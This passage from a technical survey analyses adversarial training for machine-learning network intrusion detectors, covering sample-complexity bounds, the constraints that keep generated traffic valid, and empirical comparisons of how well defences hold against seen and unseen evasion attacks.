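The largest $m$ that satisfies this is about $6.5V$ for a pool of 5 and $10.5V$ for a pool of 50. It serves as the VC dimension for the worst-case error, and the number of flows needed is roughly proportional to it, so going from 5 generators to 50 requires about 1.6 times as much data. This count applies only to single models and errors scored as right or wrong. The journal bound also covers defenders that randomise over models, as the game allows.

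Continuous losses such as cross-entropy are harder to handle. The fat-shattering dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. In 2019, Attias and colleagues claimed that this dimension for a maximum over $K$ sets of functions is at most $2\log(3K)$ times the sum of the sets' separate dimensions. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) reports a mistake in the proof and poses the general form of the bound as an open problem, though it describes the bound as probably true for maxima. The paper also proves bounds that improve on an earlier result, which measured each set's complexity at a scale finer by a factor of $\sqrt K$.

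None of these sample sizes is practical for neural networks. With $V=10{,}000$, a pool of five and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the main term $KV/\varepsilon^2$ is 20 million flows, before including the logarithm and the hidden constant. The theorems are more useful for showing how the required sample size grows than for calculating it.

### Frozen generators and rerun attacks

All of these arguments assume a list of altered versions that doesn't depend on the model. Fixed transformations and stored examples meet this condition. A frozen generator network also meets it if the developer fixes its random inputs in advance. With ten draws per flow, the network counts as ten members of the pool.

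An attack such as PGD does not meet this condition, because its output for a flow, $G_k(x;\theta)$, changes with the model. Two detectors therefore face different sets of altered flows, and the count above does not apply because it assumed that all the models label the same $Km$ inputs. A model can also do well against PGD on the training flows but not on new ones, by making its gradients misleading only on the training flows.

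Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) noted in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that adversarial training had no formal guarantee of this kind. Nobody had shown that a model trained with PGD would resist even PGD on new inputs, and in earlier experiments, deep networks trained this way often didn't.

One way to restore the argument is to count every version the attack could return. If a flow has 1,048,576 allowed versions, the count gives about $26V$, only four times the value for a pool of five. The amount of data is therefore not the main obstacle to covering a large allowed set. But the developer would have to find the worst of a million versions of each training flow, and PGD is not guaranteed to find it.

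If the allowed set is infinite, counting its members gives no limit. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, argues that robust learning requires more than minimising training error and trusting that it will stay low on new data. A class of models with finite VC dimension is still learnable if the developer knows the allowed set, but sometimes only with a predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote among several of its models.

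### When a pool covers the allowed set

The following condition for a small coverage gap is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose that every allowed version of a flow lies within distance $r$ of some pool output, and that the model's loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance. Let $x^*$ be the allowed version with the highest loss, and $G_j(x)$ a pool output within $r$ of it. Then

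$$L(\theta,x^*,y)\le L(\theta,G_j(x),y)+cr\le\max_k L(\theta,G_k(x),y)+cr.$$

Averaging over all flows gives $\text{Gap}(\theta)\le cr$.

The same inequality can rule out evasion for individual flows. With $c=2$ and $r=0.1$, the loss on any allowed version of a flow is at most 0.2 above the pool's highest loss for that flow. Evasion requires a loss above 0.69, so if the detector's lowest score on the pool's outputs for a flow is above about 0.61, no allowed version of that flow evades.

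Satisfying the condition can take a very large number of outputs. Suppose an attacker can set ten features independently, each scaled from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest change in any one feature. Four levels per feature, at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, put every value within 1/8 of a level. A pool with every combination then needs $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, outputs per flow. No arrangement with fewer outputs works, because each output covers a cube of side $2r$, and filling the space takes at least $(1/(2r))^{10}$ such cubes, which is $4^{10}$ when $r = 1/8$.

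| Levels per feature | Distance $r$ | Outputs per flow | Limit on the gap if $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1,048,576 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.125 |

Training needs many passes through the malicious flows. If a computer scores ten million flows a second, one pass through 100,000 malicious flows takes about three hours with four levels and four months with eight.

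A single output in the middle of the space achieves $r=0.5$, and a pool of five can do no better. The space has 1,024 corners, and an output that covers less than 0.5 in each direction can reach only one of them, so any smaller $r$ takes at least 1,024 outputs. With $c=2$, the limit on the gap stays at 1.00, which is too large to clear any flow. Real pools do worse because developers don't choose generators to spread their outputs evenly. PGD tends to return similar changes, and a collapsed GAN may return only one.

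The value $c=2$ may also be too low. In the first example of the stolen-file flow, adding empty packets and lengthening the transfer raised the loss from 0.03 to 1.20, an increase of 1.17. Distances on this scale are at most 1, so $c$ is at least 1.17 for that detector, and it would be much higher if the change were small.

### Why a small pool might still work

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a pool can leave most of the allowed set uncovered and still have a small gap. There are three plausible reasons this could happen, though none has been proved for traffic detectors.

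The trained model may be smooth, which means a low $c$. Giving a malicious flow a score of 0.9 and a benign one 0.1 requires the loss for the label "malicious" to differ by about 2.2 between them. With $c=2$, the loss can't differ that much between flows that differ only in the ten changeable features. A detector that smooth has to rely on features outside the attacker's control, which is what a defender would want. But pool training doesn't ensure smoothness. It lowers the loss at the pool's outputs and may leave steep rises nearby, as one-step training did with Inception v3.

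Different attacks may also exploit the same weakness. If a detector's score always falls as the attacker adds padding, the maximum permitted padding is the worst case, and a generator that adds that much covers every smaller amount. Croce and Hein relied on a similar overlap when they left the $\ell_2$ attack out of training. But a developer can't assume that attacks share a weakness. The malware detector trained on rFGSM, for example, resisted the other gradient attacks but not the Grosse attack.

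The set of feasible changes may be small because many features come from the same packets, so changing one often changes several others. If three independent choices by the attacker determined all ten features, four levels of each choice would give only 64 combinations. These would cover the set as finely as the million outputs did, provided that a small change in each choice produced a similarly small change in the features. Restrictions on valid traffic therefore help the defender by removing impossible outputs from the pool and leaving less to cover.

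A developer can't tell from the pool risk which of these holds. They have to attack the finished detector with methods from outside the pool and measure the gap.

### Learning when the allowed set is unknown

The covering argument assumes that the developer can describe the allowed set. Montasser and colleagues asked what a learner can achieve without such a description, when it can only call an attack.

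Their strongest form of access is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a model and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns an allowed version of the example that the model misclassifies or certifies that none exists. Perfect oracles for $K$ separate kinds of change are easy to combine. The learner calls each in turn, and if all $K$ certify that none exists, the model is robust to every change in the combined set. A pool of perfect searches would therefore have no coverage gap over that set, but an attacker could still go outside it by mixing two kinds of change on the same flow.

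Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, resembles adversarial training:

1. Start with any model from the set.
2. Submit the model and the next training example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns a misclassified version, add it to a permanent list with its correct label, and update the model.
4. Stop after one full pass in which the oracle finds nothing.

The number of calls depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some model in the set labels them all correctly. Suppose a detector flags every flow longer than a cutoff, and the cutoff has 1,024 possible values. A good learner predicts using the middle remaining value, so each mistake eliminates about half of them, and ten mistakes are enough to find the right one. The Littlestone dimension of this set of detectors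 is 10, although its VC dimension is 1.

Each version that the oracle returns is a mistake by the learner, so the oracle can return at most $\ell$ of them, where $\ell$ is the Littlestone dimension. If some model in the set is fully robust, Montasser and colleagues prove that CycleRobust reaches a robust error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using

$$m=O\Big(\frac{\ell+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big)\ \text{examples and}\ m\ell\ \text{oracle calls}.$$

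With 1,024 cutoffs, $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 260 examples and 2,600 calls. For a neural network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each, $\ell$ could be as high as 320,000, which gives 6.4 million examples and about two trillion calls.

A second algorithm makes the number of examples depend on the VC dimension and a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, instead of $\ell$. It needs less data, but the number of calls is exponential in the product of the squares of the two dimensions. If both equal 3, the exponent is 81 before constants and logarithms, and $2^{81}$ is about $2.4\times10^{24}$.

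Some dependence on $\ell$ is unavoidable. For every set of models, there are cases that require a number of calls at least proportional to $\log\log\ell$, and for cutoffs the number is proportional to $\ell$. This holds even if the learner knows the exact distribution of unaltered inputs, so collecting more clean traffic can't replace calls to the attack. If the cutoff can be any real number, $\ell$ is infinite and no algorithm can guarantee robust learning from calls to the attack alone, although the same detectors are learnable when the allowed set is known.

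The guarantee also weakens when no model is fully robust. A simple method then guarantees a robust error at most $\varepsilon$ above twice the lowest achievable. If the best model has a robust error of 10%, the bound is 20% plus $\varepsilon$. Montasser and colleagues remove the factor of two with another algorithm, but its number of calls grows exponentially with the number of examples.

### What an imperfect oracle costs

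PGD can't serve as a perfect oracle, because its failure to find a damaging version certifies nothing. Montasser and colleagues therefore proved a result for imperfect attackers as well. The learner attacks its current model on one fresh example after another, updates the model whenever the attack succeeds, and stops when a model has survived a long enough run. A model that loses to the attacker more than 5% of the time has less than a 0.5% chance of surviving 108 attacks in a row. With 1,024 cutoffs, the learner goes through at most 11 models, so the chance that any bad one survives is below 5%. The whole procedure takes at most $11\times108=1{,}188$ attacks. In general, the number of examples and calls is at most

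$$O\Big(\frac{\ell\log(\ell/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

An imperfect oracle therefore need not require more calls, since earlier work gives a bound of the same form for a perfect oracle. However, the guarantee is narrower because it covers only future attacks by that attacker. A stronger attacker could succeed far more often against the same model.

A pool fits this description if we treat it as a single attacker that runs all $K$ generators and returns the most damaging output. The result then covers attacks rerun on the current model, unlike the bounds for fixed lists. The attacker's method must still stay the same over time, so the result excludes a generator network that trains alongside the detector. The result also assumes that some model in the set resists the attacker completely, and it applies to this procedure, not to ordinary adversarial training.

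In their last setting, the learner keeps updating the model after release, using the altered input and correct label from each successful attack. If some model in the set is fully robust, at most $\ell$ attacks in total succeed against a suitable learner, whatever methods the attacker uses and however often they change. For the detector with 1,024 cutoffs, that means at most ten. For an intrusion detector, though, each successful attack is a real intrusion, and the defender has to discover it before the model can learn from it.

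## Keeping generated traffic valid

A generator in a traffic pool has to return flows that someone could really send and that still carry out the attack. Image attacks rarely have this problem, because a pixel can take almost any value regardless of its neighbours and the result is still an image. The features of a flow depend on each other because they all come from the same packets, which follow network protocols. Ennaji and colleagues say these dependencies are why surveys of image attacks don't carry over to intrusion detection.

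PGD run on a flow record could make the protocol half TCP and half UDP, or give a UDP flow the control flags that only TCP has. A consistent record can still be useless to an attacker, who has to send packets rather than features. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the step from packets to features is neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker can't work backwards from a record to the packets or follow a gradient through to them.

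How far an attacker can change a feature depends on what it measures.

| Kind of feature | Example | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Protocol, when the attack works only over TCP | Nothing |
| Can rise but not fall | Bytes sent, when all of them carry stolen data | Add to it |
| Tied by arithmetic | Mean packet size, bytes per second | Change it only by changing the totals or the timing |
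| Indirectly controlled | Size of the server's replies, number of recent connections by other users | Influence it without setting its value |

### One flow, broken and repaired

A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If the detector is less likely to flag flows with small packets, a generator might lower the mean to 300 and leave the other features unchanged. The resulting flow cannot exist, because 10 packets with a mean of 300 bytes contain 3,000 bytes, not 5,000.

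| Feature | Original | Generator's output | Bytes cut to fit | Small packets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Mean packet size | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Duration in seconds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Cutting the total to 3,000 bytes makes it consistent with the packet count and mean packet size, but drops 2,000 bytes of the stolen files. The last column keeps all the data and adds ten packets of 100 bytes between the original ones. The mean packet size is now 300 bytes, and both rates have risen with the totals.

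Repairing a flow changes other features too. If every original packet had 500 bytes, the standard deviation of packet size rises from 0 to 200 bytes and the minimum packet size falls from 500 to 100 bytes. A detector that uses these features may flag the repaired flow even though it did not flag the impossible record, so the program has to score each flow again after repairing it.

### Locking the features the attack needs

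The simplest safeguard is a mask like IDSGAN's, which locks some features and lets the generator change the rest.

A mask doesn't enforce relations between features. If it locks the packets, bytes and duration but leaves the mean free, it allows the impossible record above. If it also locks the mean, it excludes the repaired flow, which an attacker could send. IDSGAN's mask for denial-of-service attacks locks the duration and byte counts, so the generator can't represent padding or delay.

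### Rules and repair

A second approach is to write the relations down as rules and move each invalid record to one that satisfies them. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules from data. Their program starts with every rule expressible in a chosen form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. If the data contain SSH only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both, the surviving rules reject SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

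For NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, the program kept 5,330 rules. When an altered record breaks any of them, a constraint solver looks for new values for up to 20% of its features, starting with those that satisfy the fewest rules. If it finds no solution, the attack counts as a failure.

Sheatsley and colleagues prove that the most detailed rules accept only records already in the data, which would exclude any new variant of an attack. They therefore used the most permissive form, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. Even these rules, when learned from the training set alone, rejected 401 genuine records in the NSL-KDD test set, or 1.7%. The rules also accept impossible records, because the program groups continuous values into ranges and so can't enforce an exact product such as packets times mean size.

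Rules written by hand can. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four types: features that can't change, upper and lower bounds, data types such as whole numbers, and relations between features. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, maximises

$$L(\theta,x',y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}(x',\omega_i),$$

where each $\omega_i$ is a rule and its penalty measures how far the record $x'$ is from satisfying it. For the broken flow, the penalty could be the 200-byte difference between the stated mean and the true one.

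CAPGD also has a repair step, which recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others. For the broken flow, this gives 5,000/10 = 500, which undoes the generator's only change. The attack can then make progress only by changing the byte or packet count, as a real attacker would have to.

An expert writing rules by hand can miss a constraint, which lets invalid traffic through, or make a rule too strict, which excludes traffic that could occur. For example, one rule for the botnet data in these experiments caps packets at 1,500 bytes, although some local networks carry larger ones.

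### Patterns for each class of attack

A record can obey every network rule but no longer describe the attack. Slowloris, for example, ties up a web server by holding many connections open. A version that closes each connection immediately is valid traffic, but it wouldn't tie up the server. In *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino (2023) argues that a realistic example needs both validity (obeying the network rules) and coherence (still describing the attack).

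Vitorino's adaptative perturbation pattern method (A2PM) gives each class of attack its own patterns of change. An interval pattern moves numerical features within ranges suited to the class, and a combination pattern changes several features together to values that can occur together. A2PM can apply several patterns in sequence. Vitorino reports that the altered traffic stayed valid and coherent in tests on an enterprise network and a network of connected devices.

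Patterns based on past examples exclude new behaviour. If every recorded Slowloris connection lasted between 1 and 5 minutes, the interval would rule out one lasting 20 minutes, though the attack would still work. Intervals can also admit impossible records. A flow with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 300 bytes per packet is impossible, but it would pass if each value were normal for the class and no other pattern linked the three. Sheatsley and colleagues' check on whether an attack still works has the same two problems, because it keeps each feature within the range observed for its class.

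### Changing the packets themselves

Generating in traffic space avoids impossible arithmetic, because the program changes packets and then computes the features from them. Han and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. A GAN produces a target record that looks benign but stays close to the malicious one. The target doesn't have to correspond to real traffic.
2. A search tries out changes to the packets, extracts the features of each version, and keeps the version whose features come closest to the target.

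The search may change the timing of the original packets and insert extra ones, but it never deletes or reorders the originals. Extra packets must not disrupt the attack, break the protocol or provoke a reply. One budget limits the number of extra packets, and another limits the total time. At the larger setting, the modified traffic can have up to 50% more packets than the original and last up to five times as long. The flow in the worked example could gain up to five packets and last up to 10 seconds.

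These limits exclude some traffic that an attacker could send. The repaired flow above has ten extra packets, twice the number allowed, though few attackers would mind sending another 1,000 bytes. The permitted changes also don't include splitting a transfer across several connections.

Han and colleagues replayed the traffic for all six of their attack recordings in a test network to check that the attacks still worked. The final effect was the same every time; a port scan, for instance, would find the same open machines. However, the added delays reduced the bandwidth of the denial-of-service attacks, so whether their effect counts as the same depends on how much weakening the tester accepts.

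Replay can also pass traffic that would get a different result on a live network, where other users' packets may change any feature that counts all traffic to one destination. Han and colleagues consider this a minor problem because Kitsune, the detector they mainly tested, has no feature based on the destination alone.

### How much the rules limit an attacker

Sheatsley and colleagues ran PGD on NSL-KDD and on a dataset of phishing websites. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of the attack's outputs broke the learned rules. Repairing the outputs where possible, and counting the rest as failed attacks, restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data. They counted any wrong label as a success, including benign traffic labelled malicious, so these results don't measure how often malicious traffic evades detection.

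An attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step followed the rules much more often. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver could repair almost all of them. Much of PGD's difficulty therefore comes from changing many features at once, and attacks are still possible within the rules. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes an attack on network data that computes a single change that obeys the rules and can be used on many records. In a pool, this would be a fixed transformation that takes little compute to apply.

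CTU-13, the botnet dataset that Simonetto and colleagues used, is a harder test. Each record summarises traffic from a university network in 756 features and has to satisfy 360 rules. The attacker can change 432 of the features, but one rule prevents the attacker from reducing the number of connections. They trained five kinds of neural network and used CAPGD and MOEVA to attack the botnet records that each network had detected. MOEVA is a genetic search that tries to fool the model while keeping the change small and satisfying the rules. The combined method, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MOEVA only on records where CAPGD fails. The table shows the percentage of botnet records detected.

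| Network | Unaltered | After CAPGD | After genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

A longer search found weaknesses that the gradient attack missed even when run for longer, so a developer who tested only with gradients would wrongly conclude that the rules had made all five detectors secure. RLN's detection rate had barely dropped after 100 rounds of search, but it fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000, as did VIME's. TabTransformer and STG still resisted the search after 1,000 rounds, which may mean that they are robust or that the search is still too weak.

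CAPGD alone cut TabTransformer's detection rate from 93.6% to 10.9% on the phishing address dataset, which has 14 rules instead of 360. The contrast fits the idea that a dense set of rules blocks gradient attacks in particular, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

Testing a detector with attacks that ignore the rules for valid traffic cannot replace testing it with strong attacks that obey them. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 models on five tasks, including CTU-13. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed the rules. Relying on the easier, unconstrained test could therefore lead to choosing the wrong detector.

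In the traffic-space results of Han and colleagues, attackers could still evade detection even when every change had to work on real packets. At the larger budget, between 55.9% and 99.4% of the malicious traffic that Kitsune had originally detected got past it, depending on the attack. An attacker who didn't know which features Kitsune used still got 33.1% to 83.5% past it.

### What validity errors do to a pool

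The max rule can select an impossible record, and repairing that record can change which attack the model trains on. Suppose the detector gives the broken flow a score of 0.10, for a loss of 2.30, and gives a second generator's delayed version 0.35, for a loss of 1.05. The model then trains on the broken flow, which can't exist in real traffic. Repairing that flow raises its score to 0.45 and lowers its loss to 0.80, so the model trains on the delayed version instead.

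Training on the broken flow may also teach the detector to recognize the arithmetic error (10 times 300 isn't 5,000) rather than the attack, although a one-line check could catch that error. This would reduce the detector's loss and improve the training figures, but real attacks would work as well as before.

A developer can prevent this by having the program repair and check each generator's output before the max rule compares losses. If an output is still invalid, the program replaces it with the unaltered flow. Simonetto and colleagues use this replacement in *TabularBench* when they test models. In training, it would give an invalid output the loss of the unaltered flow, which is usually too low for the max rule to select.

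Training on invalid examples can still help. Simonetto and colleagues also trained their CTU-13 detectors on PGD examples, and VIME's detection rate under the combined attack rose from 40.8% to 94.0%. Standard PGD doesn't enforce traffic rules, and their own gradient attack had found no valid examples that evaded the undefended VIME. Training on the PGD examples evidently still helped, at least against 100 rounds of search. When Han and colleagues retrained detectors on the GAN's target records, however, the protection against their packet-level attack was weak and unstable. They thought this was because the attack could still exploit the same vulnerable features.

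A mask that is too strict leaves usable attacks in the coverage gap. If it stops the generator from changing a flow's duration, for example, the detector never trains on a slowed transfer. Pool risk can fall whether the developer removes an impossible flow or a real threat, so a drop doesn't reveal the mistake.

The developer can measure the two errors separately. Running the validity check on genuine traffic that wasn't used to write the rules shows how much it wrongly excludes, as with the 1.7% of NSL-KDD records. To see how much it wrongly admits, the developer can try to build and replay packets for a sample of accepted records. This second test takes far more work and isn't possible for datasets that supply only the features.

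## Results in network intrusion detection

Studies of intrusion detection often train on several attacks without applying the max rule. Some train one detector per attack, while others mix the outputs of all the attacks into one training set, which is closer to the average rule. Papers call all of these designs adversarial training, so a reader has to check the method section to see which design a result applies to.

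### How the studies use their attacks

In *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (2019), Rana Abou Khamis, Omair Shafiq and Ashraf Matrawy state the min-max objective and use four attacks, but they train a separate detector on each. One of the attacks, BGA, produces several altered versions of a record and keeps the one with the highest loss, but the program never compares that version with the results of the other three attacks.

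*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras) outlines a mixing method that adds altered flows to the original training set and retrains the detectors. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) mixes the outputs of eight attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) trains on PGD alone, so there is no choice of attacks to make.

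Two recent systems choose among defences. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor et al., 2025) builds ten defences and trains a second model to pick one for each flow. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combines six classifiers and weights them according to the kind of attack it infers. Both systems select for the best defence while the detector is in use, whereas the max rule selects the worst attack during training.

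| Study | Design | Attacks | Main dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abou Khamis and colleagues | Separate detector for each attack | 4 | UNSW-NB15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixing | 5 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
| Alatawi | Mixing | 8 | NF-UQ-NIDS |
| Nasir and colleagues | One training attack | 1 | UNSW-NB15 |
| Chen, Gungor and colleagues | Ten defences and a selector | 9 | Four datasets |
| Olukola and Rahimi | Weights fitted to each kind of attack | 7 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |

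The 2019 study and the four from 2025 and 2026 show how well protection against one attack carries over to another, which determines how much a pool can cover. None of them trains a detector on the strongest of several attacks for each flow, so their results don't test the max rule on network traffic.

### One detector for each attack

Abou Khamis and colleagues used 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15, of which 45,332 were malicious and 37,000 benign. They kept the 28 most useful features and trained a network with hidden layers of 300, 100 and 40 units. They took the dFGSM, rFGSM, BGA and BCA attacks from the malware experiment by Al-Dujaili and colleagues and adapted them from binary features to continuous ones. Each attack ran for 50 steps and altered only malicious records. The table shows the percentage of malicious records that evaded each detector, and its last column shows the percentage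 of benign records that each detector flagged.

| Attack used in training | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 64.4 | 5.9 |
| dFGSM | 17.5 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| rFGSM | 23.3 | 19.1 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 5.4 |
| BGA | 21.3 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 3.7 |
| BCA | 21.5 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 21.6 | 3.9 |

The four adversarially trained detectors missed an average of 20.0% of records under the attack they had trained on and 21.9% under the other three. Protection carried over to other attacks far better than in the malware experiment. Under dFGSM, the BCA-trained model missed 21.5% of records here, compared with 99.5% of malware in that experiment. The attacks may be more alike on continuous features, since all four follow the gradient of the same loss. The test also had no counterpart to the Grosse attack, the one attack that often evaded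 the best malware detector.

Many of the remaining misses probably have little to do with the attacks. The miss rate under attack is near 20%, and the undefended detector missed 18.4% of malicious records even when they were unaltered.

The table doesn't give the union evasion rate. For the dFGSM-trained detector it is at least 23.0%, because BCA alone achieves that. It could be as high as 74.2%, the sum of the row, if each attack succeeded on different records. The true figure is probably near the low end, since records that are hard to detect even when unaltered are likely to evade detection under every attack.

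In a second experiment, Abou Khamis and colleagues first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted combinations. Sixteen combinations kept 95% of the variation in the data. The adversarially trained detectors now missed 2.9 to 5.0% of malicious records, and the researchers attribute the improvement to PCA.

PCA wasn't the only change. The new network had three layers of 200 units and trained for 150 passes instead of 100, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Even without adversarial training, it missed 5.9% of unaltered malicious records, down from 18.4%. False alarms were higher, at 7.2% for the undefended detector and 8.0 to 10.4% for the others.

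The second set of results is also suspiciously even. Under each of the four attacks, the dFGSM-trained detector missed 4.1% of records and the rFGSM-trained detector missed 3.8%, so the attacks may have changed hardly any of the detectors' decisions. The detectors could be robust, or the attacks' searches could have stalled. During training, the searches found about one distinct altered version of each malicious record, compared with almost eight for rFGSM in the first experiment. This is consistent with stalling but doesn't prove it. Testing the detectors with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help show which explanation is right.

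### Mixing several attacks into one training set

Zhang and colleagues gave their attackers much less freedom. The attackers could see only whether the detector blocked a flow, and could change only 22 features, mostly measures of timing. They could change each feature by at most 20%, and had to keep the altered mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation consistent with one another. The five attacks succeeded up to 35.7% of the time against three kinds of neural network, each more than 98.7% accurate on unaltered traffic. In the 2019 study, the undefended detector missed nearly everything under three of the four attacks, but those attacks could change all 28 features.

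Zhang and colleagues then combined retraining on altered flows with two other defences: voting among the three networks and checking for the repeated queries that these attacks depend on. They report detection rates of nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic. These rates cover all three defences, so they don't measure the benefit of retraining alone. They also report that the defences work on a second dataset, but this tests them under different network conditions, not against different attacks.

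Alatawi's study, from September 2026, is a larger test of mixing, with 6.3 million records from NF-UQ-NIDS. This dataset combines several older collections in NetFlow, a standard format for summarizing network connections. Alatawi ran eight attacks against one neural network and used the altered records to test 15 detectors, including decision trees, linear models and other neural networks. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that crosses a model's decision boundary) transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88%.

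As a defence, Alatawi added 820,903 altered records from all eight attacks to the training data under a separate label, so the detector had to classify traffic as normal, attack or adversarial. An altered record counts as evading the detector only if it is classified as normal, so classifying it as an attack still counts as detection. The table gives the average success rate of the eight attacks in percent.

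| Detector | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Undefended models | 56 |
| Ensembles of undefended models | 52 to 60 |
| Single models trained on mixed attacks | 25 |
| Ensemble trained on mixed attacks | 3 |

The 56% figure comes from Alatawi's detailed results; the abstract and conclusion give 41%. The improvement is large either way, but mixing attacks in training didn't protect equally against all of them. The single models trained on all eight attacks reduced PGD's success to 5% and FGSM's to 3%. ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model, still succeeded 44% of the time. One version of the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 39% of the time, even though an ensemble with no adversarial training had held it to 9%.

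The final ensemble, which combined many decision trees, reduced the evasion rate to zero for seven of the eight attacks and left it at 27% for ZOO. The average over the eight attacks is 3%, but an attacker who has all eight can use ZOO on every flow. The union evasion rate is therefore about 27%, nine times the average.

Alatawi generated the training and test examples with the same eight attacks, all aimed at the same undefended network, so only the test flows were new. The experiment therefore shows that the sampling error in the earlier division of the true robust risk is small, but it does not measure the coverage gap.

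Another of Alatawi's results gives reason to expect a gap. A second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had altered a record, and it was essentially perfect on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. Each attack evidently leaves recognisable traces in the features. A detector with a separate "adversarial" label can learn those traces without learning anything general about evasion, and a new attack might not leave them. Alatawi warns that the classifier's score does not measure performance on unseen attacks and leaves those to future work.

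Results are also mixed in the earlier work that Alatawi reviews. This includes GADoT, a 2021 method that uses a GAN to adversarially train a detector of denial-of-service traffic, and a 2020 study in which adversarial training did little to protect a GAN-based detector from FGSM. Alatawi concludes that adversarial training may help against attacks similar to those used in training, but that its effect on more varied attacks is still an open question.

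### Seen and unseen attacks side by side

Four of the studies allow some comparison between attacks a system trained on and attacks it did not. They use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a row. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of malicious flows caught. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with rare classes given the same weight as common ones.

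| Study | Measure (%) | Seen attack | Unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abou Khamis and colleagues | Malicious records missed, first experiment | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Nasir and colleagues | Accuracy | 33.2 (PGD) | 31.5 (FGSM), 42.5 (transferred) |
| Olukola and Rahimi, PGD-trained baseline | Accuracy | 96.5 (PGD) | 53.4 (noise), 48.9 (constant shift) |
| Chen, Gungor and colleagues, WUSTL-IIoT | Macro-F1 on DeepFool | 36.2 | 1.0 |
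| Chen, Gungor and colleagues, Edge-IIoTset | Macro-F1 on CaFA | 70.5 | 31.1 |

The first two rows show little or no loss on unseen attacks, but those attacks were closely related to the training attack, as FGSM is to PGD. In the other rows, the unseen attacks are of a different kind, and performance drops sharply. Each result has its own complications.

#### SAGE: the selector fails on a withheld attack

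SAGE is the only one of these systems whose developers withheld attack types. They altered traffic with nine attacks at four strengths and recorded which of ten defences worked best on each altered flow. Four of the defences were forms of adversarial training, and the rest included adding random noise and simplifying the input. They then trained a tree-based classifier to predict the best defence from a flow's features.

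With all nine attacks in its training data, SAGE outperformed the best single defence on all four datasets. On UNSW-NB15, the average macro-F1 under attack rose from 76.2% to 85.0%. The headline improvement of 201% comes from WUSTL-IIoT, an industrial traffic dataset, where the average rose only from 59.5% to 61.4%. The 201% figure is an average of nine percentage improvements, including one of 1,800% for DeepFool, where the score rose from 2.1% to 40.5%. On five of the nine attacks, SAGE did worse than the best single defence.

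Chen, Gungor and colleagues then removed up to three attacks from the selector's training data: AutoPGD (which adjusts its own step size), DeepFool, and CaFA (which respects constraints on the data). Scores on a withheld attack fell sharply, as the table shows, to about the level of a detector with no defence, which scored 1.4% on DeepFool and 30.0% on CaFA in the same two datasets.

A selector that always picked the best of the ten defences for each flow would have scored 64.1% on DeepFool, so the failure came from choosing badly. On the new attack CaFA, the best single defence scored 55.2%, so using it for every flow would have worked better than switching. This comparison slightly favours the single defence, because the developers chose it using results on all nine attacks.

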